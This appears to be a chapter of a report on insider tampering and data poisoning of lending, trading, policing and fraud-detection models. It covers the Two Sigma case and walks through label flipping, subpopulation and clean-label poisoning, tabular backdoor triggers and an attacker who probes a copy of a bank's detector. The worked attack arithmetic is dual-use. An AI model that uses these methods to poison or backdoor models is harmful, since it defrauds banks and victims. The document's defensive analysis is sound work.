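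Their explanation depends on soft information, which is anything about a borrower or a house that a lender can't easily document or prove to someone else. A loan officer might learn in an interview that the applicant's job is shaky, or discover that an appraiser inflated the value of the house. Suppose an interview costs $100 and saves an average of $500 in losses on a loan the lender keeps, for a gain of $400. If the lender sells nine loans out of ten, the average saving falls to $50, less than the interview costs. Investors would not pay extra for the interview because they could not verify it. The lender then approves people it would once have turned down, and on paper they look just like the people it would have accepted.

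Interest rates fit this account. The borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained only 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates in 1997, but almost 50 per cent by 2006, which suggests that lenders were paying attention to little else.

Rajan and colleagues then built a default model from loans issued between 1997 and 2000, when lenders sold a smaller share of their loans, and applied it to loans issued from 2001 onwards. It predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitisation did. The error was largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, for whom soft information is most valuable, and smaller for those with fully documented income and assets. As a check, they fitted a model on the earlier part of the low-securitisation period and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000. Its errors averaged about zero, so the method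 alone did not cause the failure.

The model already underpredicted defaults on loans issued from 2001 to 2004, while house prices were rising, but falling prices probably contributed to defaults on later loans. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test that kept updating the model with newer loans and allowed for price changes in each state. About half of the error remained. In the published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), they argue that regulators who rely on such models have the same problem, because lenders' own actions can undermine the models. This is a version of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that statistical relationships measured under one set of rules may not hold after the rules change.

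This account belongs here because its symptoms closely resemble those of tampering, although nobody had to falsify a record. A bank that sees unexpected defaults among borrowers with low scores can't tell from the defaults alone whether its staff have falsified figures, its lenders have become careless or the economy has worsened. The remedy depends on the cause. Refitting the model on newer loans makes sense if lenders have changed, since those loans reflect the new behaviour, but if staff are falsifying figures, it feeds more of those figures into the model.

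### Fourteen trading models at Two Sigma

Many employees at Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund company, could change the models themselves, whereas Berg's loan officers could change only the cases that a model scored. Two Sigma trades on forecasts from many models, each predicting the future price of shares or other assets. It kept some of the models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns data into a forecast, in a shared database. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong in a 2025 order settling its case against the company.

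Staff had warned senior managers in early 2019 that too many people could edit the database, according to the account of the order in Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. Several people, including a company co-founder, suggested fixes but could not agree on one. In January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this". The company acted only in June 2022, after an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models and colleagues had to restore them before the market opened. It then let only certain engineers edit the parameters and required everyone else to send them a written request.

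This closed off direct access, but the engineers carried out the change requests, or tickets, without reviewing whether the changes made sense. Between 2021 and 2023 one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes that affected 14 live models, according to Carlton Fields' *Builder of investment models deviates from blueprint*, a law firm's summary of the order. The employee or their direct reports had developed all 14. The changes made some clients' funds perform about $165 million worse than they should have, and others more than $400 million better. The company discovered the changes once it began to monitor the parameters.

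Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying wrongdoing, and it repaid the $165 million to the clients who had lost out. The models had departed from the strategy that clients had signed up for, producing large unintended gains as well as losses. A reviewer who looked only for losses might have missed much of the damage.

In September 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought separate cases against Jian Wu, a former senior vice president at Two Sigma. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Wu told the company his models produced unique forecasts, and then changed them so that they effectively reproduced the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

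If ten models each control a tenth of a fund's money and someone secretly makes the tenth copy the first, the first model's forecasts now control a fifth of the money, and any mistake in them costs twice as much. The copy still looks accurate because its forecasts are as good as the original's, but it gives the fund nothing new. The SEC alleges that the changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

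According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, Wu waited to change the models until the company had approved and released them, and also tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform. When the company found the changes, Wu allegedly made more to cover them up. The alleged motive was pay. Wu received about $23 million for 2022, up from $2.8 million for 2021, and spent part of it on a Manhattan apartment that prosecutors want to seize, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025).

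No court has tested these allegations. Wu faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and there was no public report of an arrest, a plea or a trial by early December 2026.

Wu had already responded in a New York court filing in December 2023, after Two Sigma blamed an unnamed researcher in a letter to investors and the *Wall Street Journal* named Wu. Wu did not deny that researchers changed live models. According to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*, Wu said that this was common practice, that no formal policy required approval, and that other teams decided which models to use and how much weight to give them. Wu blamed any loss on the company's "abysmally weak controls" and announced plans to sue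 for defamation, a claim Two Sigma called frivolous. A lawyer who had represented Wu in the earlier dispute did not immediately respond to questions about the criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint.

Wu's defence agrees with the SEC's finding that staff could edit parameters too freely, but the two disagree about whether Wu meant to deceive the company. If prosecutors can prove their allegation that Wu made further changes after the discovery, those changes would be hard to explain as routine maintenance.

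This was parameter tampering. In their announcements, the SEC and the prosecutors described altered parameters and misleading test data but did not mention any change to the models' training data. As with the edited scorecard table described earlier, comparing the live parameters with the approved ones would have exposed the changes. The weakness in the company's controls is also relevant to data poisoning. Restricting write access to a few engineers does little if they will make any change a colleague requests, and changes to training labels could easily go through the same kind of ticket queue.

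### Falsified police records

In policing, the people who produce the data often have a direct interest in what it shows. Some American police departments use predictive policing systems, which draw on past crime reports, arrests and other records to forecast where crime is likely or who may be involved. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) asked what happens when a department feeds such a system records from a period when its officers were breaking the law.

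AI Now researchers looked for places with both unlawful policing and predictive systems. They compared the findings of US Department of Justice investigations with public information about which departments used such systems, according to MuckRock's *Predictive policing in DOJ-cited jurisdictions is bad policy, AI Now says*. They identified 13 jurisdictions and examined Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County in Arizona in detail. Schultz explained in *Predictive policing is tainted by 'dirty data,' study finds* (2019) that those three had extensive evidence of corrupt or unlawful policing, along with past or present use of predictive systems or serious interest in them.

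Much of what Richardson and colleagues call dirty data comes from bias, such as officers stopping people of one race more than others, but some of it is falsified. A draft of their article lists systematic data manipulation, false police reports and planted evidence among the practices that can corrupt police records. They also discuss "juking the stats", a phrase from the television series *The Wire* for manipulating crime figures and arrest patterns so that crime appears to fall.

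Police can falsify records by hiding crimes or by inventing them, and the two would affect a model in opposite ways. Suppose two districts each have 200 burglaries, but in one of them a commander under pressure to show results has officers record 50 as lost property. The model's training data would then contain 150 burglaries for that district and 200 for the other. If the department divides 70 patrol shifts in proportion to those figures, the first district gets 30 and the second gets 40, although they need the same number. Planted evidence adds crimes to the record. If officers plant drugs on people in one neighbourhood, the model will send more patrols there, and the extra patrols will record more offences.

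The distortion from planted drugs can sustain itself long after the officers responsible have left. Police mostly record crime where they look for it or where people report it, so a model that sends patrols away from an area also reduces the chance of finding out that it was wrong. Similarly, a bank never observes whether the loan applicants it refused would have repaid. Richardson and colleagues conclude that systems built on such police records cannot escape their legacy, and that vendors have not given enough assurance that they can separate out the bad data.

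The study establishes that falsified records and predictive systems existed in the same departments. This shows a serious risk, and Richardson and colleagues use the word "risk" in their summary. It is weaker evidence about any particular forecast, because it doesn't show that a system learned from a given false report or that a patrol or stop followed. Officers also falsified records to improve crime figures or secure arrests, rather than to influence forecasts.

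### Opportunity, motive and the missing step

In these cases, insiders could tamper without breaking into anything, and the institutions' ordinary checks failed to stop them for years. Each of the 5,634 loan officers in the sample from the European bank could change the figures that determined a decision. Two Sigma's modellers could change the models, at first directly and later by asking for changes. Police officers write the only official account of many of the events they record.

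The motive is just as clear. In each case, people were judged by a number they could influence. That number was lending volume for the loan officers, the apparent performance of the models for Wu, if the charges are right, and the crime rate for police commanders. The sums did not have to be large. The loan officers Berg studied falsified customers' debts for a fee on a consumer loan of a few thousand euros.

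None of these cases is a documented example of an insider altering training data to change what a model would learn. The loan officers come closest, because the bank could later refit its model on records containing their false entries. But they were each trying to get one loan past the existing model, so their conduct is closer to evasion by an insider, with contaminated training data as a by-product.

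Incentives may explain this. A loan officer who hides a customer's debts earns the fee the same day. One who wanted to weaken how the model treats debt would have to falsify many files, wait for the model to be retrained, and then share the benefit with thousands of competing colleagues. Wu allegedly had the skill to attempt something subtler, but a changed parameter took effect in live trading and could count towards that year's pay. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who expects to profit from the same weakness repeatedly, such as a fraud ring with a contact in the team that labels alerts, or an employee who sells approvals. None of these cases involves such a scheme, so this is only an inference from incentives.

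The absence of a known example is weak evidence that training data isn't being poisoned this way. Each of these cases came to light through a source that the people involved did not control: an archive that loan officers had not heard of, new monitoring of a parameter database, and federal investigations of police departments. Exposing poisoned training data would take a similar source, such as a preserved copy of the original label, which a bank doesn't have if it keeps only the last version of each record.

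## Kinds of poisoning attack on labels and records

Spam filters gave researchers an early chance to study models that learn from data their opponents can write. Bayesian filters, the usual kind in the early 2000s, counted how often each word appeared in a user's spam and legitimate mail. If "meeting" appeared in 20 of 100 legitimate messages and 1 of 100 spam messages, the filter treated it as a sign of legitimate mail. Users kept training the filter by marking messages as spam, so any message a spammer sent could become a training record.

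In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, added common English words to the spam on which they trained and tested a filter. The filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so it blocked more legitimate mail. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

Other results from those years were weaker. John Graham-Cumming got only 0.04 per cent of messages through by adding random words. A small set of words did work, but finding it took 10,000 messages to a single user and a way of tracking which ones arrived. Wittel and Wu beat the SpamBayes filter with 50 common words per message but failed against CRM114, and critics complained that their test messages lacked most of the header information that filters rely on. In 2005 Lowd and Meek got spam through by adding words typical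 of legitimate mail, but found that retraining the filter stopped the attack, even when the new training data included the attack messages.

Much of this work was on evasion rather than poisoning, but the studies already showed that an attack can work on one model and fail on another, and that feedback helps an attacker a great deal.

### The attacker's choice and the bank's training

Researchers usually write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another:

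- Attacker: choose D′ from B(D, m) to make G(θ*) as large as possible.
- Bank: θ* is the θ that makes the total of ℓ(θ; x, y), over all records (x, y) in D′, as small as possible.

D is the honest training data, in which each record has features x and a label y. The budget m is the number of records the attacker can change. B(D, m) is the set of datasets the attacker could make from D with at most m changes, and D′ is the one the attacker picks. θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, such as the points in a scorecard. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on one record, so it is large if the model gave a borrower a 5 per cent chance of default and the borrower defaulted. θ* is the value of θ after the bank trains on D′.

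G is the attacker's gain. For a vandal, it could be the model's total error. For someone with a loan application pending, it could be 1 if the model approves the application and 0 otherwise. An attacker who wants to stay hidden also requires that decisions on other cases hardly change. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines target damage as the rise in the model's error rate on the cases the attacker chose, and collateral damage as the rise on all the others.

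An exact solution is hard to find because the attacker has to predict how training will respond to every candidate D′, and there are more than 10^47 ways to choose 11 records out of 100,000. Even linear models, which add up weighted features as a scorecard does, present this difficulty. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the fewest label changes that would alter one decision of a linear model is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers therefore use approximations or design the poison on a stand-in model. An insider may need neither, because simple arithmetic is sometimes enough.

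The attacks below differ in the changes B allows (to labels, features or whole records) or in what G rewards, such as damage to one group or a secret trigger.

### Flipped labels

Label flipping requires only write access to outcomes. Imagine a bank with 100,000 past loans, 200 of which went to borrowers who are alike in every feature the model uses. Thirty of the 200 defaulted (15 per cent), and the bank lends only if the predicted risk is below 10 per cent, so it refuses new applicants of this type. A collections clerk then relabels 11 of the defaults as repaid, because relabelling ten would leave the rate at exactly 10 per cent. The recorded rate falls to 19 in 200, or 9.5 per cent, and after the next retraining the bank accepts all new applicants of this type.

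The clerk has changed the labels on 0.011 per cent of the records and left all the features accurate. If the bank had 3,000 defaults in total, its overall default rate drops from 3 per cent to 2.989 per cent, which nobody would notice.

The example assumes that the model bases its decisions about these 200 people on their own records, as a decision tree does when they have a branch to themselves. A scorecard uses the same points for many kinds of borrower, so 11 flips would barely change it. Gupta's team estimated how many flips it takes to change one applicant's decision in a linear model, using 11,200 loan records and 2,800 test applicants. The exact number was too hard to compute, so they calculated lower and upper bounds, which averaged 111 and 3,548 flips, or 1 and 32 per cent of the records.

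The upper figure is probably too high for a real attack, because Gupta and colleagues count every past borrower whose outcome the altered model gets wrong, and any linear model gets many wrong on loan data. They also ran an older method that requires knowledge of the bank's model and loss function. It found a set of flips for only 60 per cent of the applicants, but needed an average of just 42 flips for those. When the team trained models on the poisoned data, the older method produced the wanted decision 46 per cent of the time and their own method 93 per cent.

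Flipping labels at random does general damage. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), Kure, Sarkar and colleagues trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on a dataset of 1,000,000 insurance claims. After they flipped 5 per cent of the labels, the model's recall for fraud, meaning the share of fraudulent claims it caught, fell from 88 to 47 per cent.

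Kure and colleagues report inconsistent results for the model after poisoning. They give a recall of 47 per cent, a false positive rate of 2.8 per cent and a precision of 38 per cent. All three can be true only if about 3.5 per cent of the tested claims were fraudulent, but then accuracy would be about 95 per cent, not the 74.5 per cent they report. They also describe the attack in two ways, as flipping 5 per cent of the fraud labels and as flipping 5 per cent of fraud and non-fraud labels alike. With a million claims, 35,000 of them fraudulent, the first would change 1,750 labels and the second 50,000.

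Their description also has the labels flipped before the claims were split into training and test sets. If the test claims had flipped labels too, recall would have fallen even for an unharmed model. For example, if 5 per cent of claims are fraudulent and someone flips 5 per cent of all labels, half of the recorded frauds are really legitimate claims. A model that still catches 88 per cent of the true frauds would then have a measured recall of about 44 per cent.

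Another test of random forests found far less damage. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a random forest classifying handwritten digits lost at most 0.75 points of accuracy at every flipping rate up to 20 per cent, while logistic regression, a linear model, lost 7 points at the highest rate. The comparison is rough, because classifying digits is much easier than detecting fraud and no digit is as rare as a fraudulent claim. Still, the fall from 88 to 47 per cent is weak evidence of what flipping 5 per cent of labels would do to a real insurer.

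### Added records

Many people who can't edit a label can still submit cases, including insurance brokers, branch staff and customers with several accounts. They can poison the training data without altering existing records, but their new records have to look genuine.

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for the German insurer Debeka, tested this on two insurance datasets in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*. For the first, they trained models to predict how much a health insurance customer would claim, using data on 11,123 customers. Adding one invented customer with a low claim halved the predicted claim for a person with the same details, both in a neural network and in a model built from decision trees. Adding a few more records also lowered predictions for people who shared only a few chosen details, such as a disease, a city and a job. The models' overall error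 did not noticeably change, even with 30 records added. A broker who sells more policies when premiums are low would have a motive to add such records.

The attack mostly failed on the second dataset, which had 12,335 real car insurance claims for training. The team usually had to add at least 200 copies of a claim before the model stopped flagging it as fraud. When they varied the copies to look less suspicious, the copies barely affected the tree model. The best result, 40 copies against the neural network, depended on a misspelled car make, "Mecedes", that occurred only three times in the training data.

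Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The health data had few features, and some important ones had rare values that a model could easily link to a false outcome. The fraud models were simpler, and the tree model became far easier to poison when the team made it much more complex. The fraud models also flagged about 44 per cent of legitimate claims, so the poison had to change a model's output a lot to get a claim passed.

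Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes a similar test for online shops, where an order counts as fraudulent if the customer never pays. Adding 100 orders cut a linear model's accuracy from 91.5 to 56 per cent, close to guessing. The accuracy of a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes, fell from 95 to 81.5 per cent. The researchers generated a small dataset, so 100 orders may have been a large share of it. According to the article, a customer can also flip a label without access to the shop's systems by paying for an order late, which changes its status from fraudulent to legitimate.

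### Altered features and deleted records

An attacker can move the group of 200 borrowers below the cut-off in other ways, and each leaves a different trace.

| Change | Records touched | Group's recorded defaults | What a simple count would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel defaults as repaid | 11 | 19 of 200 (9.5%) | 11 fewer defaults |
| Delete defaults | 12 | 18 of 188 (9.6%) | 12 fewer records |
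| Edit a feature so that defaulters leave the group | 12 | 18 of 188 (9.6%) | 12 fewer people with that feature value |
| Swap the feature between 11 defaulters in the group and 11 good borrowers outside it | 22 | 19 of 200 (9.5%) | Nothing |
| Add invented repaid loans | 101 | 30 of 301 (just under 10%) | 101 more records |

The swap is the hardest to see because it changes only the link between the feature and the outcome. The numbers of records, defaults and people with each feature value stay the same. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) calls this associative poisoning and ranks attacks by what a defender would have to compare with the clean data. A defender can catch an attack that changes the number of records by counting them, but has to check a column's values to catch a change in that column. To catch a swap, the defender has to check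 every pair of columns, which means 4,950 pairs for a dataset with 100 columns.

Mohus and colleagues proved that such a change does not alter each column's totals, then tested it on two image generators. They changed how often pairs of features appeared together in the generated pictures, while each feature stayed about as common and the pictures looked as good as before. They did not test a credit or fraud model. The arithmetic in the table holds for any dataset, but a real lending model uses many features at once and might react less than the simple group in the table does.

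Editing features requires write access to the stored records or to the form where staff first enter them. The loan officers at the European bank had that access. Zeng's team lists research on feature poisoning in price forecasting and transaction grouping.

To delete records, an attacker needs access to storage or control over which cases go into the training sample. There is little evidence on such attacks. Yang, Jain and Wallace asked in 2023 how many training points someone would have to remove to flip a prediction, and theorists have worked out limits on what removal can do, but most experiments on credit and insurance data test adding or changing records instead.

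### Poison aimed at one group

Jagielski's team studied attackers who want the model to fail on one subgroup and work normally for everyone else. The attacker can't see or edit existing records, but has a separate sample of similar data. The attacker picks a group from that sample and adds training records that resemble the group but have the wrong label. The model then makes wrong decisions about new members of the group, even though their own records haven't been altered.

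Part of the work used UCI Adult, 48,843 American census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, which is a reasonable stand-in for a lending decision. The team sorted people into 100 clusters and attacked them one at a time. The error rate within a cluster rose by 66.7 percentage points in the worst case, and by an average of 36.7 points across the five worst-hit clusters. According to the text, the worst case took 48 added records, but the results table lists 48 as the size of the cluster. The attacker added two records for each existing member in that test, so the true number may be nearer 96. Either number is a tiny share of the data. In a smaller attack, with one added record per member, error outside the five worst-hit clusters rose by an average of 1.4 points.

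Jagielski and colleagues also proved that a model is vulnerable to this attack if it judges each group only by that group's own records. If n records fall into k groups, some attack that adds at most n/k records will change the model more often than not. For 100,000 records in 500 groups, n/k is 200. Real models share information between groups to some extent, and many of the groups in the experiments were hard to damage.

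*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examined why some subgroups are more susceptible to poisoning than others, using a linear model and a smaller, balanced version of the same census data. In 1,602 of the 4,338 subgroups, the model trained on clean data already gave the answers the attacker wanted. An attacker who can choose among groups would start with those the model is least sure about, because decisions about them are easy to change. A defender could look for the same groups before an attacker does.

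### Poison with correct labels

Some poisoning attacks involve no false labels, so a bank can't catch them by checking labels. F-Secure's *Data poisoning in action* gives an example from online shopping. An attacker places several orders and pays for them, using the same name, address and other details that they plan to use for fraud later. The fraud model learns that orders with these details get paid for. The attacker then orders again and doesn't pay.

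This attack requires only an ordinary customer account, although it costs money. Every label is correct, every payment matches, and the model's performance on other customers stays the same. Researchers in Milan assumed the same kind of attacker in a study of bank fraud detectors, because the bank assigns the labels.

Poison with correct labels is usually less efficient than poison with changed labels. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested it on several datasets, including 589,000 loan records. In records that already had the label they wanted, they set one feature to a value 10 per cent beyond its normal range, which a basic validity check could catch. On the loan data this worked about as well as changing the labels too, but it needed about twice the poisoning rate. On a dataset of seven forest types, it reached only 83 per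 cent success against XGBoost, a popular tree-based model.

### Backdoors in tabular data

A backdoored model gives normal answers to normal cases and the attacker's answer whenever a trigger is present. In a loan file, the trigger might be an odd but possible combination, such as a 37-month term, three dependants and "boat repair" as the purpose. The attacker puts the combination into a number of past cases, marks them as repaid, and later gives accomplices the same details to enter in new applications. This kind of backdoor requires the attacker to alter both features and labels in the training data and to have some control over the new applications.

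Pleiter and colleagues built triggers from three features. Each value was common in the data, but the combination appeared in no clean record. In most tests, poisoning up to 3 per cent of the records made the models give the attacker's answer to nearly all triggered cases. Accuracy on clean loan records stayed at about 66 or 67 per cent. Three per cent of a dataset that size is thousands of records, far more than a single clerk handles, but someone who can run a script on the database could alter that many.

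Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, got similar results with fewer records. Their trigger shifts many features slightly, including categories such as marital status that earlier methods had not changed. They poisoned 1 per cent of 11,162 records from a bank's marketing campaign, or about 110 records. XGBoost then gave the attacker's chosen answer in 94 or 95 per cent of triggered cases, depending on which answer that was. Its accuracy on clean cases was about 85 per cent with or without the poison. They had designed the trigger on a different model, so they did not need to know that the target model was XGBoost.

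Reported success rates can be misleading. For card payments, Tajalli and colleagues report that the model classified 99.87 per cent of triggered cases as legitimate. But 99.8 per cent of the payments in that dataset were legitimate, so a model with no backdoor could have scored about the same. A useful test would count only fraudulent payments that the clean model had caught. Results also vary a lot by dataset. When the team reran the earlier attack by Pleiter's group, it worked 99 per cent of the time against XGBoost on the bank marketing data and 19 per cent on census data.

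Poisoned data may take effect without waiting for retraining in newer models. A tabular foundation model doesn't need retraining on a bank's cases. It uses a set of labelled example rows when it makes a prediction, much as a language model uses examples in its prompt, so whoever controls the rows could change decisions the same day. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes label flipping and backdoors in those rows, with triggers that range from a slight shift in a feature to a value ten standard deviations from the average.

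### Attacks that make unequal treatment worse

Poisoning a small group takes fewer changed labels. In the borrower example, 11 flipped labels changed decisions for 200 people, while a group of 2,000 with the same default rate would take 101. The attack can also make the bank refuse a group it would have accepted. If a group of 200 has 16 defaults, or 8 per cent, the bank accepts it. Relabelling four repaid loans as defaults raises the rate to 10 per cent, and the bank starts refusing everyone in the group, so it gets no new repayment records that could reveal the mistake.

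Jagielski's team measured this kind of harm on the census data. They chose groups by race, sex and education and added two mislabelled records for every member. Accuracy for Black women whose highest qualification was a high school diploma fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) presents an attack that optimises the poison to widen the differences in how a model treats groups. The attack worked both when the attackers had full access to the model and when they designed the poison on a substitute.

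Rules meant to make a model fair can let an attacker do more damage. Suppose a bank requires its model to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in a large group and a small one. The small group has 100 creditworthy borrowers on file, and the model approves all of them. An attacker adds 25 records of people from the small group with terrible finances who supposedly repaid. The model now approves 100 of the 125 people recorded as creditworthy in that group, or 80 per cent. To restore equality, the bank has to approve people with terrible finances or turn away a fifth of the good applicants in the large group.

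*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) reports attacks on models trained under fairness constraints, using census data and COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants. In the more effective attacks, most of the poison consisted of records from the smallest subgroup, minority members with a positive label. Banks that use such constraints would need to check the records of small groups especially carefully. The attacks are not a reason to drop the constraints, since an unconstrained model can also be poisoned against a small group.

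### How much the attacker has to know

Several of these attacks require more knowledge than most insiders have. The attack in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) requires the original training data and a complete target model, which is the model the attacker wants the bank to end up with. The older label-flipping method that Gupta's team used for comparison requires the bank's model and loss function, as do attacks based on influence functions, which estimate how much each training record affects a given prediction. A data scientist who builds the model might know all this, but a claims adjuster or a collections clerk would not.

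Other attacks need the data but not the model. Tajalli's attacker can read the whole training set, as can Pleiter's, who does not know what kind of model will learn from it. Gupta's attacker knows the records and that the model is linear. A database administrator fits this description well. Jagielski's attacker needs only similar data from elsewhere and the type of model. Knowing the type matters. In an image test, grouping the pictures with a different network from the one under attack reduced the average damage to the five worst-hit groups from about 62 percentage points to about 16.

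Random label flipping and relabelling the 11 loans require the least knowledge. The clerk has to know the cut-off and roughly how the model groups borrowers, and might learn both from a few rejected applications. These attacks are limited by the number of records one person can change unnoticed. A clerk might manage to relabel 11 loans over a year, but few insiders could flip 50,000 labels.

Even an attacker with plenty of access can get wrong how the company prepares its training data. Kühlem's team points out that a company may delete duplicates before training, which would reduce 200 copies of a false claim to one. It may also drop features that have little effect on the outcome. An attacker who ties the poison to customers in one city gains nothing if city is one of the dropped features.

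## How a fraud detector can be poisoned through its own retraining

Fraudsters can get false labels into a bank's records without being able to edit them. If a fraud detector misses a fraudulent payment and the customer never complains, the bank labels the payment legitimate and uses it to train the next version. Researchers have measured what an attacker could gain this way, but they have usually assumed that the bank's staff label cases honestly.

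### How a missed fraud becomes a training record

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes the process, based on a system that the team's industrial partner used routinely. The terminal checks the PIN and the balance, and simple rules block obvious frauds. The company authorises all other payments, then scores them using hand-written rules and a trained model. Investigators take the payments with the highest scores, phone the cardholders and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent. In the experiments, investigators could check 100 cards a day. One dataset held more than 54 million payments from ten months, or roughly 180,000 a day, so investigators never looked at nearly all of the payments.

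If the cardholder doesn't dispute those payments, they enter the training data as genuine after a waiting period of perhaps a month. The company usually retrains the model daily.

Undetected fraud can raise the amount at which a retrained model starts flagging payments. Suppose a bank's model estimates risk from the amount alone, by drawing a straight line between two groups of past transfers. Of 100 transfers of about €300, 6 were fraudulent, and of 100 transfers of about €500, 12 were. The estimated risk reaches 10 per cent at €433, and the bank flags anything above that amount. A fraud ring then makes 20 transfers of €300. The model flags none of them and no customer complains, so the bank records all 20 as genuine. The fraud rate at €300 falls to 6 in 120, or 5 per cent, and after retraining the line reaches 10 per cent at €443. The ring can now send €440, which the old model would have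 flagged. If the bank had identified the 20 transfers as fraudulent, the recorded rate at €300 would have risen to about 22 per cent, and the new model would have flagged transfers of €300 too.

Retraining less often would slow this down, but it would also make the detector worse at picking out fraud. Dal Pozzolo's team found that a model trained on the latest week of payments picked out fraud better than one trained on payments about a week older. The first model was idealised, since no company has correct labels for every payment that soon. The comparison still shows why a bank wants fresh data, as customers' habits and fraudsters' methods keep changing.

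### Labels that arrive late or not at all

Waiting longer for complaints gives cleaner labels but an older model. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly use observation windows of 120 days or more to evaluate fraud models. A company that retrains daily or weekly cannot wait that long for complaints about its newest cases.

On some platforms, the labels miss a large share of the fraud. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a case in which a new detection method flagged accounts that were not on the platform's list of known fraudsters. The researchers reviewed 20 of these accounts. All 20 had since been deactivated, and the case notes were consistent with payment fraud. A model trained on that list would have learned to treat those accounts as harmless.

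Companies also have few confirmed frauds to learn from. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the payment systems of Ant International, which intervenes on only 0.5 per cent of payments because each intervention inconveniences honest customers. The training data for its digital wallet business contained 732 confirmed bad payments. A model first trained on 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories needed only 76 of those cases to beat a model trained from scratch on all 732.

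That helps a company short of labels, but it probably also makes each label more valuable to an attacker. Someone who recoded eight of the 76 cases as genuine would remove more than a tenth of the labelled fraud the model learns from. Han and colleagues did not test this, and what the model learns from unlabelled histories might limit the damage.

### Thirty victims at an Italian bank

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated an attacker who exploits this loop for profit. They used two sets of real transfers from an Italian bank, 583,920 from 2012–13 and 470,950 from 2014–15. Experts had checked both sets and found only legitimate transfers, so the team added artificial frauds, amounting to about 1 per cent of each set. They also added a small number of real frauds to the later set.

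The attacker has malware on the victims' devices, can see their past transfers and can send money in their names. The attack then repeats the following steps:

1. The attacker drafts a transfer that resembles the victim's habits in amount and timing.
2. The attacker tests it on a private imitation of the bank's detector, which the team calls the Oracle. If the Oracle classifies it as fraud, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, or gives up when the sum is no longer worth stealing.
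3. The attacker submits the transfer. If the bank's detector flags it, the bank freezes the account and the victim is safe.
4. If the detector passes it, the transfer enters the training data as legitimate. The attacker waits for the bank to retrain and then tries larger or more frequent transfers.

The team tested three levels of attacker knowledge about the detector. With full knowledge, the Oracle is an exact copy of the detector. With partial knowledge, the attacker knows the features and the retraining schedule but not the algorithm or the training data. With no knowledge, the attacker has only some of the victims' past transfers and, as in the partial case, trains the Oracle on the older dataset.

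Each simulated attack targeted 30 victims for two months, and the team averaged the results of three runs. The team tested three strategies, which increased the stolen amounts slowly, moderately or fast, against six kinds of detector retrained every week or every two weeks. Before the attack, the detectors caught 90 to 94 per cent of ordinary frauds and wrongly flagged 4 to 9 per cent of legitimate transfers.

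An attacker with full knowledge was never caught. The largest loss was €1,029,231, in an attack on a support vector machine. Judging by the reported poisoning rate, this took about 170 transfers, or 0.035 per cent of the data.

When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the detectors eventually protected between 53 and 91 per cent of the victims (the team's summary gives the lower figure as 55), but often too late. Average losses ranged from €41,995 to €388,342 per attack, or about €1,400 to €12,900 per victim. The choice of model mattered more than the attacker's extra knowledge. Losses with random forests ranged from €41,995 to €105,473, while the worst losses came with logistic regression and support vector machines. Against XGBoost, the fast strategy stole more with no knowledge (€264,530) than with partial knowledge (€190,480).

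The retraining schedule made little difference overall. The main exception was the neural network under an attacker with full knowledge, where the bank lost between €728,843 and €913,697 with weekly retraining, almost double its losses with retraining every two weeks. All the detectors gave recent transfers more weight, with a six-month-old transfer counting 37 per cent as much as a new one. This helps a model keep up with customers' habits, but it also gives recent poisoned transfers more influence.

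The largest figures depend on victims who don't complain. Paladini and colleagues assume that only a flag from the detector protects a victim, so the million-euro result requires 30 people to lose an average of €34,000 each within two months without alerting the bank. A single complaint would stop the thefts from that account and could lead the bank to correct the labels. The Oracle may also have been unrealistically good, because its training data came from the same bank as the detector's.

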